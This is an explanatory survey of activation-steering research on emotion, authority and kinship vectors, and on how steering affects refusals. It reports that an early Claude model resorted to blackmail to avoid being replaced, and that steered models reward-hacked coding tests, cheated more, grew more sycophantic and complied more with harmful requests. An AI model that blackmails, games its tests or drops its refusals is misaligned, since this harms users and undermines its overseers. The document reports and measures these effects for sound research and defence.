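When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, grief fell into the same group as sadness and melancholy. They also used the logit lens to see which tokens each vector makes more likely. The top five for "sad" were "mour" (the start of "mourning"), "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying". The sadness vector seems to include a good deal of grief, so turning it up might well produce text about mourning.

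In a principal component analysis of the vectors, the first axis tracks how pleasant an emotion is. It has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second axis tracks arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Together the two axes account for only about two fifths of the variation between vectors, so emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally intense can still have different vectors.

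Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising and expected even simple word vectors to show something similar. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the vectors on a version of Gemma 2 27B not trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories by Claude. The correlations were 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. "Grief-stricken" was in a group of 32 words with "sad", "heartbroken" and "melancholy", but also with "bored" and "lazy". Much of this structure was already present in the model's input vectors for single tokens, before any layer had run, although arousal was mostly absent.

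*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports the pleasantness axis in two smaller open-weight models too, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Correlations for the arousal axis depended heavily on which model had written the stories, peaking at about 0.2 or lower with one set and above 0.4 with the other. It is therefore worth trying more than one set of stories when building a control for the intensity of grief.

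### Effects on preferences and decisions

To test whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. From the choices they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

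They then split the activities into two halves and steered the model by adding a vector only to the words describing the activities in one half. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then win 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the earlier correlation between activation and preference (r = 0.85).

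That is good evidence that the vectors influence choices rather than just accompany them, but weaker evidence that steering changed anything like a mood. The researchers added the vector to the description of an activity, so it may have made the activity itself seem hostile, as an unpleasant adjective would. The test also covers only stated preferences, and the experiments on risk-taking showed how far a model's answers about itself can differ from what it does.

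Other experiments tested how steering affects behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary published with the paper, describes a test in which Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way, so the 22 per cent rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

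Stronger steering did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, whereas increasing "calm" reduced it. A user who wanted a more relaxed assistant could easily mistake these for the same adjustment.

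The second test of conduct used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. A model could still pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the tests instead of solving the problem. Steering towards "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. When the researchers steered away from calm, the model's text filled with capital letters and outbursts. Steering towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so someone judging the vector by the tone of the text could have concluded that it had no effect.

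Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors affect sycophancy. Suppressing pleasant emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering open models towards lower arousal reduced agreement with the user's stated opinion from 97 to 84 per cent on one benchmark. Steering pleasantness had less predictable effects. Lowering it cut agreement from 78 to 47 per cent on political questions, but on the first benchmark agreement fell whether pleasantness was lowered (to 91 per cent) or raised (to 85 per cent).

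Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations. The company adds that none of the results show whether a model feels anything. A vector that makes Claude act as a desperate person might is evidence about how the model produces behaviour, but the experiments would give the same results whether or not the model experienced anything.

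### Emotion steering in open models

Some emotions seem to damage text more than others. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell anger from joy in Llama 3 70B and used the probes' directions as steering vectors. The prompt was only "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which way the researchers had steered.

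| Steering | Emotional tone (10 is most positive) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Towards anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The raters agreed closely, so the change in tone is not in doubt. But the angry sentences were barely coherent, and about two fifths of their recognisable words were expletives. Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger pushed the activations into a region the model had never encountered, or that safety training had made negative emotions harder to reach. Steering through a neutral direction first didn't make the sentences more coherent. However, Choi and Weber used the same steering strength throughout, and a strength that suits joy may be too high for anger. The raters also saw no unsteered sentences, so the results don't show how cheerful the model's sentences would have been without steering.

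Steering at lower strengths can produce readable text for unpleasant emotions. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with groups of SAE features, chosen using words that people associate with each emotion. The models wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier scored the sentences for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Stronger steering raised the score for the intended emotion and generally lowered the scores for the others. This is some evidence that steering can target a specific emotion, at least when distinguishing between emotions as different as joy and fear.

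For subtler emotions, Wu and colleagues give only examples, which vary in quality. Steering towards calm changed a hungry diner's impatience to quiet contentment. Steering towards amusement made a frustrated shopper "Disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic", which is milder than frustration but hardly amusement.

An informal experiment tested steering in a situation closer to one where a grief control would matter. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to comfort a woman whose dog had died. Without steering, it offered sympathy and suggested making a photo album, talking to friends and perhaps seeing a counsellor. With a weak sadness vector, it wrote an elegy that contained none of those suggestions. At medium strength it wrote an archaic lament, and at full strength its output broke down into repeated fragments.

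Some other vectors produced stranger mistakes at low strength. With the happiness vector, the model wrote about looking forward to the next time Alice would cuddle her dead dog. With the anger vector, it invented a cancer that had killed the dog and wrote furiously about the disease. The disgust vector produced a cheerful description of the dog running through heaven, and revulsion appeared only at medium strength. Each setting was tested with only one reply, so any of these details could be due to chance. Still, the experiment is a warning that a vector can change what a reply claims as well as how it sounds.

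Emotion steering can also have effects unrelated to emotion. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that steering activated Chinese-language tokens in a Qwen model. In the experiment with Alice, the disgust vector at full strength also produced a run of Chinese characters.

### Four things a grief vector might change

These experiments measure different things, but a builder could take any of them as evidence that a vector "works" for an emotion. A builder with a grief vector should check at least four effects separately.

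| Possible effect | What it might look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A soup recipe mentions a funeral | Ask about unrelated subjects and count references to death |
| Tone | The recipe keeps to cooking but sounds mournful | Have people rate the mood of replies that don't mention death |
| Reading of the user | A message about a child leaving for university gets condolences | Ask the steered model what the writers of various messages feel |
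| Decisions | The model advises a user to put off selling a house | Offer fixed choices and compare the answers with and without steering |

Topic is the hardest of these to keep out of the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the topics can't distinguish grief from joy, but the events in the stories still can. One topic is a neighbour who wants to install a fence. To make that story about grief, a writer will probably bring in a death, perhaps by having the new fence replace one that the character's late husband built. The vector would then capture the husband's death along with the feeling.

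Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, detected 12 emotions in stories that never named them, using only the average of each story's static word vectors. These vectors give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so the average ignores word order and context. A story about a given emotion scored higher for it than a story about another emotion 84 to 88 per cent of the time. A vector that detects grief in stories may therefore be responding largely to the words that tend to appear in stories about grief.

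Claude's emotion vectors respond to more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which a user reports taking a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Barenholtz doesn't claim that word associations explain the steering results. The two findings are compatible, since a vector can represent an emotion and still carry some of the vocabulary that goes with it.

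A grief vector may be poorly suited to helping a model recognise a user's grief, because the emotions active just before a reply seem to reflect the reply more than the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a good reply, such as one from a person who isn't worried about weeks of chest pain. The emotions active at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those active just before the reply, when "loving" became more active in all eight cases. The activations just before the reply also predicted its emotional content better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

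Claude also represents the emotion of whoever is speaking separately from the other person's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the vectors built from stories overlap with the representations of the speaker's emotion rather than the other person's. Adding the "grief-stricken" vector while the model writes a reply would therefore probably make the assistant sound bereaved. Most bereaved users would presumably want something closer to "loving", and the elegy for Alice's dog fits that guess.

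A slider would also use the vector differently than the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are mainly local, representing whichever emotion matters most to the current or upcoming text rather than continuously tracking how anyone feels. If Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions and may then return to representing the assistant's. A slider that adds grief to every token, including those in a later question about train times, keeps the activation high when it would normally have fallen. An adaptive method that varies the strength from token to token would suit an emotion better than a constant strength.

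Builders are most likely to miss steering's effect on decisions, as the example of the composed but cheating programmer showed. The experiments on conduct in Anthropic's summary used vectors such as "desperate", "calm", "angry" and "nervous", so they don't show whether grief would make a model more cautious, more reckless or neither. A provider planning to offer a grief control to bereaved people would need to find out.

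### Telling grief from sadness

None of these studies compares steering grief with steering sadness. Wu and colleagues' classifier had a label for sadness but none for grief, and the experiment with the dog used only a sadness vector. Choi and Weber's data included comments labelled "grief". They asked three models to name the emotion in each comment, and "grief" is missing from all three lists of correct answers, while "sadness" appears between 235 and 744 times. The models did badly at the task overall, and comments about grief may have been rare, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to separate the two emotions.

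The geometry gives another reason for doubt. If two vectors have the same length, the share of their squared length that tells them apart is

*(1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2*

That share was 5 to 8 per cent for the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, which mostly failed the competing-target test. Vectors for near-synonymous emotions are much closer to each other. Hollowell reports a cosine of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared", which makes the share less than 1 per cent, and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy", which makes it just over 1 per cent. If "grief-stricken" and "sad" are nearly as similar, adding either vector would have almost the same effect.

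Hollowell also looked at the passages that activated each vector most strongly in 47,274 documents. The top twenty passages for each of sixteen fear vectors made 320 entries, but these contained only 72 different peaks. Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". Near-synonyms among unpleasant, low-intensity emotions were active together less often than the similarity of their vectors would suggest. Sadness and grief may belong to that group, which would be a more hopeful sign for grief, but this finding concerns detection and may not carry over to steering.

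A fair attempt to separate grief from sadness would subtract the activations for sad stories from those for grief stories on the same topics. This would cancel most of what the two emotions share, which subtracting the average of 171 emotions leaves in. The resulting vector could mainly represent death, however. To prevent that, some of the sad stories should involve a death, such as a stranger's death that a character reads about, and some of the grief stories should involve a different loss, such as the end of a marriage or career.

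Grief and sadness also need separate scores. Grief can include anger, guilt, relief or numbness, so a text may express it without sounding especially sad, and a person can feel sad without having lost anyone. A grief score could measure longing for what is gone, disbelief that it is gone, and habits that continue as if it were still there. A sadness score could measure low spirits whatever the cause. If instructions can separate the two scores but the vectors can't, the control should be labeled "sadness", and a user who wants grief will get closer to it by asking for it in words.

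## Steering authority and kinship

A slider labelled "authority" could make a model defer to bosses and elders, sound like one of them, or act as if someone had given it permission. A builder has to choose among these meanings before collecting any text. Kinship has a clearer meaning, but it links one particular person to another, and a vector that adds the same numbers to every token may be unable to represent who is whose mother.

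### Three meanings of authority

Respecting authority can conflict with sounding authoritative. A clerk who respects rank, for example, speaks humbly to a manager. A steering vector built from examples of both could make a model deferential in one answer and bossy in the next, so each meaning needs its own contrasting examples and its own test.

| Meaning | Text with it | Text without it | What to score |
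|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for hierarchy | A pupil obeys a rule because the head teacher made it | The pupil obeys the rule because it seems sensible | Verdicts on people who disobey |
| Commanding manner | "Take the pan off the heat now." | "You could perhaps take the pan off the heat." | Tone of advice on neutral subjects |
| Permission to act | An assistant deletes old files after the owner agrees | The assistant deletes them without asking | Whether the model takes steps its instructions forbid |

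Within each row, the other two meanings stay roughly the same. The cooking instructions, for example, never mention rank or permission.

Steering political authority, meaning state power as opposed to individual liberty, would need yet another contrast, and the choice of layer affects what the vector captures. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues built vectors for several political concepts in Llama 3 8B. When they used principal component analysis, the vectors for authority and economic equality had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Steering with the authority vector at layer 8 would probably have shifted the model's views on economic equality too.

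The evidence on permission comes from one informal experiment, *Emotion steering moves cheat*. An independent researcher built a vector from stories about authorised and unauthorised AI agents, then used it to steer a 2-billion-parameter model that had a chance to cheat in coding tasks. In most conditions, steering towards permission made the model cheat more often, and steering away from it made it cheat less. The AI judges that scored the answers agreed only moderately, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If larger models behave similarly, a control for confident tone that also steers towards permission will change the model's actions as well as its tone.

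### Authority as a moral value

Most research on steering authority concerns respect for hierarchy. It draws on *moral foundations theory*, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for all five in 14 open-weight models. The 14 were base and instruction-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

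Their authority vector comes from one-sentence scenes, mostly written by GPT-5 mini and checked by people. Of these, 217 are about authority and 216 are about social norms. The social-norm scenes show people breaking a convention without doing anything immoral. The vector is the mean activation at the last token of the authority scenes minus the same mean for the social-norm scenes.

The scenes generally show someone doing wrong, so an authority scene might show a pupil defying a teacher. The vector may therefore represent that respect for authority is at issue, rather than approval of authority. It would then detect the subject well, but it is less clear that adding it would make a model more respectful.

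To find out, Yu and colleagues gave the steered models a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. They scored each item by its expected rating, which weights every answer by the probability the model gives it:

*score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)*

A model equally likely to answer 3 or 4 scores 3.5. This scoring method picks up small shifts, including some that would never change the answer a user sees.

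They set steering strength as a fraction of the usual length of the activations at the layer where they added the vector, and tried seven values from −0.20 to +0.20. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose roughly in a straight line with steering strength. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-trained version of Qwen3 30B.

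This response is more regular than steering usually produces, partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. For each combination, they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those where a straight line fitted well. Nearly every model therefore has some layer where the vector works on this questionnaire, but a typical layer may not work, and steering may not change how the model writes about teachers and judges.

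Authority was also hard to steer in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Yu and colleagues describe in most detail. The slope for authority was the lowest of the five foundations, about a sixth of the slope for care (0.041 against 0.239). Yet across the base models, the vectors detected authority more clearly than any other foundation in real Reddit posts. Again, how easily a concept can be detected seems to be a poor guide to how easily it can be steered, although the two findings come from different versions of the models.

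Yu and colleagues suspect that instruction training partly merges authority with ordinary social norms. If so, subtracting the social-norm scenes would also remove some of the authority concept that the builder wanted to keep.

### Steering authority with SAE features

SAE features offer a way around this. Yu and colleagues took the ten features whose directions were closest to each foundation's vector, rescaled them to equal length and added them together. Across five foundations and four models, this sum had a steeper effect than the original vector in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, it moved authority and loyalty, which the original vectors had barely moved.

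SAE features had done badly in earlier comparisons on concepts chosen in advance. Here, the builder used a contrast vector to choose the features, so they didn't have to trust the features' labels. The method may work well because it starts from a reasonable direction and removes some of its irrelevant parts.

However, steering with the features lowered the instruction-trained Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four possible answers per question, by about 3.4 percentage points at the highest strength in either direction. The original vector lowered it by at most 0.6 points. The other three models lost no more than 1.3 points with the features.

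It is also easy to mix different meanings of authority when choosing features. GPT-5.1 labelled the features from the passages that activated them most, and human reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of the labels. Some of the authority features in the Llama model respond to government rules or to ranks in a company. Two others concern a manner of speaking. One is labelled "Polite, expert-style, authoritative explanatory answers to questions", and the other responds to teacher-like feedback. A builder who wants respect for hierarchy should leave these two out, then check whether the questionnaire effect remains.

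To measure how much steering with the original vectors affects general abilities, Yu and colleagues tested 11 of the 14 models on 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the main range of strengths, up to 0.20 in either direction, no model lost more than 2.25 points and nine lost less than one. At twice that strength, the worst loss was 5.2 points.

One of the models in this test, the instruction-trained Qwen3 30B, scored only 26 per cent without steering. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so its stable score under steering is weak evidence that steering does no harm. Each multiple-choice answer also takes only one token, so a strength of 0.20 may be safe for choosing an answer but still degrade a page of prose.

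### Whether loyalty and sanctity move too

If a control for authority also makes a model more loyal to groups and more concerned with purity, it needs a different label. Yu and colleagues scored each vector only on the moral foundation it was meant to steer, so their steering results don't show whether this happens, but their measurements of the activations do suggest an answer.

In all 14 models, posts about loyalty were hard to tell apart from posts about authority, separated by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations. Sanctity was further from authority than loyalty was in 12 models. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, sanctity was 0.82 standard deviations from authority, and loyalty was 0.07. Fairness was usually closer to authority than to care, which the theory wouldn't predict. An authority vector would therefore probably raise loyalty as well, might raise fairness, and should affect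 sanctity less.

Andersen and Dichas (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. They built a loyalty vector from a single pair of Norwegian sentences, one expressing loyalty to family, group and country and the other expressing betrayal of all three. They then steered the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and scored all five foundations on a scale from 6 to 36. The questionnaire's "purity" is the same foundation as sanctity.

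| Foundation | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Half the gap between adding and subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | −1.45 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | −1.40 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | +2.35 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | +2.50 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | +2.15 |

Adding the loyalty vector raised authority more than it raised loyalty. Subtracting it raised loyalty by one point instead of lowering it. Much of the effect was the same in both directions. High scores fell and low scores rose, which flattened the profile.

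The last column removes that shared effect, leaving only what depends on the direction of steering. Loyalty, authority and purity move by almost the same amount, and care and fairness move the other way. So the vector does have a moral direction, but it steers loyalty, authority and purity as a group.

Some of this is reasonable, because people who value loyalty more tend to value authority more too. Among the 1,282 Norwegians who answered the questionnaire, scores for these three foundations correlated at 0.64 to 0.67. A good loyalty control might therefore move authority a little, but it should move loyalty most.

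Andersen and Dichas built a vector from a sentence about being loyal, respecting authority and preserving traditions, together with its negation. They didn't build one for authority alone. The combined vector lowered Gemma's authority score slightly, from 22.1 to 21.5, while a vector built from a sentence about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly raised it to 30.5. Someone choosing between the two vectors by their source sentences would therefore have picked the wrong one to raise the authority score.

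These failures are evidence against vectors made this simply more than against steering authority in general. Each vector came from one pair of sentences, and the researchers used one layer and a strength they had chosen on another model. The loyalty vector did even worse on two Qwen3 models, which gave nearly the same score for every foundation. In the three models that passed a check for attentive answers, instructions to adopt a persona worked much better. On a measure combining both groups of foundations, personas built around loyalty, authority and purity scored 20 to 33 points apart from those built around care and fairness.

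The next experiment should score each vector from *Tracing Moral Foundations* on all five foundations, since the vectors and the questionnaire already exist. All five vectors were made by subtracting the same social-norm scenes, so they may share a general moral component, much as the vectors for two ethical theories shared a request to apply a framework. A second version should therefore subtract loyalty scenes from authority scenes.

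Some evidence suggests that the effects reach beyond one questionnaire. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between care and authority scenes and tested it on a separate questionnaire about personal values. Theory predicts that steering towards authority will favour tradition and conformity over concern for others' welfare. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, though some of the measures overlap and half would be right by chance. Answers to a question about where the model falls between liberal and conservative moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

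### Why kinship is different

"Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ana is Ben's daughter" are both about family, and both could appear in an affectionate story. "Ana is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ana's parent" are even closer, because they use the same words but reverse who is the parent. A steering control for kinship would have to move a model from one of these facts to the other.

If someone builds a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on stories about colleagues from its activations on stories about families, the vector will pick up births, kitchens and affection. Adding it will probably produce more of them, but nothing in the vector specifies that Ben is the parent.

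A small invented example shows the difficulty. Each activation has two numbers, one for how strongly the text concerns family and one for the person's generation. Ana is at (1, 3) and Ben is at (1, 2), so Ana is one generation above Ben. Adding (4, 0) to every token moves them to (5, 3) and (5, 2), which makes the text more about family but leaves Ana above Ben. Adding (0, 4) changes the generation numbers directly, to 7 and 6, and Ana is still above Ben. For any two activations *a* and *b*, adding the same vector cancels out of the difference:

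*(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b*

To reverse the relation, the builder has to change Ana and Ben differently.

In real models, later layers aren't linear, so adding the same vector at every token can still change an answer about Ana and Ben. But nothing in the vector identifies Ben. It might bias the answer towards whoever the text mentions first, or disrupt the model's processing enough to make the answer wrong, and neither effect would be control over kinship.

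In some languages, the word for a relative depends on who is speaking. A Korean woman calls her older brother *oppa*, while a man calls his *hyeong*. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tests models on 25 kinship relations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, using birthday greetings and wedding invitations. Its prompts must specify the speaker's position or gender whenever the correct term depends on it. A vector for "older brother" can't supply the right Korean word without the speaker's gender.

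In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), four models were more likely to answer questions about the same network of relations correctly when the questions used ordinary kinship terms. A vector that only makes family vocabulary more prominent might therefore change a model's accuracy on family puzzles, so an improvement would be weak evidence that the vector controls how the model represents who is related to whom.

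### How models retrieve family ties

Research on factual recall gives another reason to doubt that one added vector can stand for a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what turns a model's activation for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into its activation for an answer, such as "trumpet". They approximated the step with a matrix and an offset:

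*answer = Ws + b*

Here *s* is the subject's activation. The matrix *W* gives how much each number in the answer's activation changes when each number in the subject's activation changes slightly. The researchers averaged *W* over eight examples of the relation.

Steering corresponds to the simpler formula *answer = s + b*, with no matrix. Suppose Ben is at (1, 2), his sister Cleo is at (1, 5) and their mother Ana is at (1, 9). We must add (0, 7) to Ben's position and (0, 4) to Cleo's to get Ana's, so no single *b* works exactly for both. A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, followed by an offset of (0, 9), gives Ana's position for both children.

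Hernandez and colleagues tried both formulas on 47 relations in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The matrix formula matched the model's own answers more than 60 per cent of the time for almost half of the relations. Adding a fixed vector did worse for every type of relation they tested. They also used the matrix in reverse to change an answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar", but the change needed depended on both the old answer and the new one.

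Family ties are among the relations that this method handles worst. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B. The approximation matched the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5 per cent for a person's father. They chose the layer and scaling that worked best on the same people they used for scoring, so even 7.5 per cent is a favourable estimate.

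Rohweder and colleagues argue that a relation is easier to decode when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. They measured prominence by having the model continue neutral prompts, such as one about what the subject is best known for. The continuations mentioned a city's country 96 per cent of the time, a person's father 11 per cent and a person's mother 10 per cent. Fathers and mothers were even harder to decode than they would have predicted from a separate measure of prominence, probably because almost every person in the data has a different father and mother.

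*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports better results for linear methods in general. Its readouts, trained on more examples per relation, recovered facts that the earlier method had missed. For facts about people, they reached 0.69 on a ranking score, where 1 means the right answer always comes first and a right answer in second place earns 0.5. The paper's examples of such facts are birthplace and occupation, which many people share. A better readout might still identify fathers, so the 7.5 per cent figure doesn't prove that family ties have no linear form.

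These experiments concern famous people whose relatives appeared in the training data. A user is more likely to type in facts about their own family, and the model has to track those facts within the conversation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies how models do this, using invented texts about cities, occupations and objects.

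In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The model's activations place each fact in something like a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each relation, both in order of appearance. Berlin is in row two, column two. Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough to read the row and the column.

Dai and colleagues then moved facts around this grid by adding the average difference between neighbouring columns at a chosen token. The model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the one from the next column. Disturbing activations along random directions had little effect on accuracy, so the grid does seem to affect the answer.

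This is the closest existing work to steering who is whose parent, but it depends on adding the vector at particular tokens. The positions mean something like "second person, second relation", so the same vector could change a home city in one text and a job in another, and none of the vectors specifically means "mother". Family ties are also harder to steer than home cities because both ends of the relation are people, so Ana can be both Ben's mother and someone else's daughter.

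### Concept vectors and one-way relations

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether ordinary concept vectors capture the direction of a relation. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* calls a broader concept the "parent" and a narrower one the "child". For example, "group" is the parent of "abelian group", a special kind of group. Like parenthood in a family, this relation runs only one way.

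Gangloff compared vectors for 97 mathematical structures. The more distantly two concepts were related, the lower a text about one scored on the vector for the other. But the vectors didn't reliably reflect which concept was broader. Every abelian group is a group, for example, so a text about abelian groups should score higher on the vector for groups than a text about groups scores on the vector for abelian groups. The expected order held for 54 to 59 per cent of the 520 pairs, which was not distinguishable from chance.

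Counting words in the same texts gave similar results, which makes sense because word counts ignore order. They can't distinguish "every abelian group is a group" from its reverse, or the sentence that makes Ana Ben's parent from the one that makes Ben Ana's parent.

The models did contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a classifier on activations from statements that a particular object belongs to a particular structure, then tested whether it could separate true statements from near misses for structures left out of its training. The classifier scored about 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 32-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

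Vectors built differently also captured some of this. Gangloff asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether an object belongs to a structure, and recorded the activation at the object's name. Each vector was the average activation for objects that belong minus the average for those that don't. These vectors scored 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vectors. But when the models read ordinary texts about the objects, the new vectors got at most two of the six hardest comparisons right.

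Gangloff suggests that a vector for a relation might need activations from the tokens of both objects. For kinship, that would mean recording activations at both Ana's name and Ben's. The mathematical result is only an analogy, and it concerns detecting a relation, not steering it. Still, it suggests that a family vector may fail because the builder didn't record activations at the right tokens, rather than because the model doesn't represent kinship.

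### A test for steering kinship

No published experiment seems to have steered kinship directly. One could start with short stories such as "Ana is Ben's parent. Ana and Ben went to the market." Each name should appear equally often as parent and child, and half of the stories should say "Ben is Ana's child" instead. Otherwise the vector might represent a particular name or whoever is mentioned first. Using "parent" rather than "mother" or "father" keeps the gender of a name from revealing who the parent is.

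The builder should record activations at the names in the second sentence. When the model processes "Ana" at the start of the story, it hasn't yet read that Ana is anyone's parent. The role vector is then

*r = mean(parent's name) − mean(child's name)*

To reverse the roles, the builder subtracts *r* at Ana's name and adds it at Ben's:

*Ana′ = Ana − r* and *Ben′ = Ben + r*

If the two activations initially differ by exactly *r*, this swaps their positions along the role direction. The steered model should then answer that Ben is the parent and was born first. Another pair in the same story, Cleo and Dan, should keep their roles. Separate scores for family words and warmth would show whether steering had also changed the topic or tone.

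The opening sentence remains in the text, so later tokens can still attend to it, and this may override the change. A second version of the test should therefore block attention to that sentence. If the swap works only when attention is blocked, the name tokens encode the roles, but the model normally also uses the opening sentence to determine them.

Several comparisons are needed to interpret a success:

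- Adding *r* at every token tests the usual form of steering, which should leave the roles as they were.
- Random vectors of the same length, added at the two names, show how often any disturbance produces a swap.
- Exchanging the names in the text itself checks that the model can answer the questions correctly.
- A vector for manager and employee, built in the same way, tests whether *r* represents parenthood or seniority in general.

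Parents and managers both have authority over someone, so comparing the parent and manager vectors tests whether the parent vector represents kinship or just authority. If both are equally good at reversing the roles of parent and child, neither is a kinship vector.

A harder version could use larger families. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes a family of 33 people across five generations, which would allow questions about grandparents, aunts and cousins. If the model works out other relations from the parent link, changing one parent should change the grandparents too. Some versions should replace "parent" with an invented word that the text defines, since familiar vocabulary makes these problems easier.

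Even if the steering worked completely, a slider would be inconvenient because the user would have to specify which two people's relationship to change. Typing "Ben is Ana's parent" would be just as easy.

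## Measuring what steering does to a model's safeguards

A vector meant only to make a model write shorter answers can also make it comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but refusal depends on the same activations that steering changes.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect for two kinds of vector that a developer might well want. One made a model more willing to follow ordinary requests, and the other made it write in JSON, a common data format. Both weakened refusals, partly by making the model less likely to start its reply with the few stock words that usually open a refusal. Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

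### A fair test of refusals

To measure the effect, researchers give a model the same harmful requests with and without the vector and count the harmful answers:

*compliance rate = harmful answers ÷ all answers*

Many studies use JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The test also needs random vectors as a control and a check that the answers make sense. The invented results below for a formality vector show why.

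| Steering | Refusals or safe answers | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Random vectors (average) | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Formality vector | 86 | 11 | 3 |
| Formality vector, doubled | 30 | 6 | 64 |

Steering with the formality vector produces nine more harmful answers than leaving the model unsteered. Steering with random vectors produces three more than the unsteered baseline, so about six of the nine are due to the formality vector's direction and the rest to the size of the disturbance. The control should average over many random vectors, since some increase harmful answers much more than others.

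Doubling the strength raises the harmful share of coherent answers from about a ninth to a sixth. The number of harmful answers still falls, from 11 to 6, because most of the answers are now gibberish. A test that counts gibberish as safe will therefore make a steering control look safer than it is at its highest settings.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3 per cent, even if the requests are a random sample of those it will face. The tester should also send harmless requests, since a vector that makes the model refuse everything would produce no harmful answers either.

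### Random vectors and harmless labels

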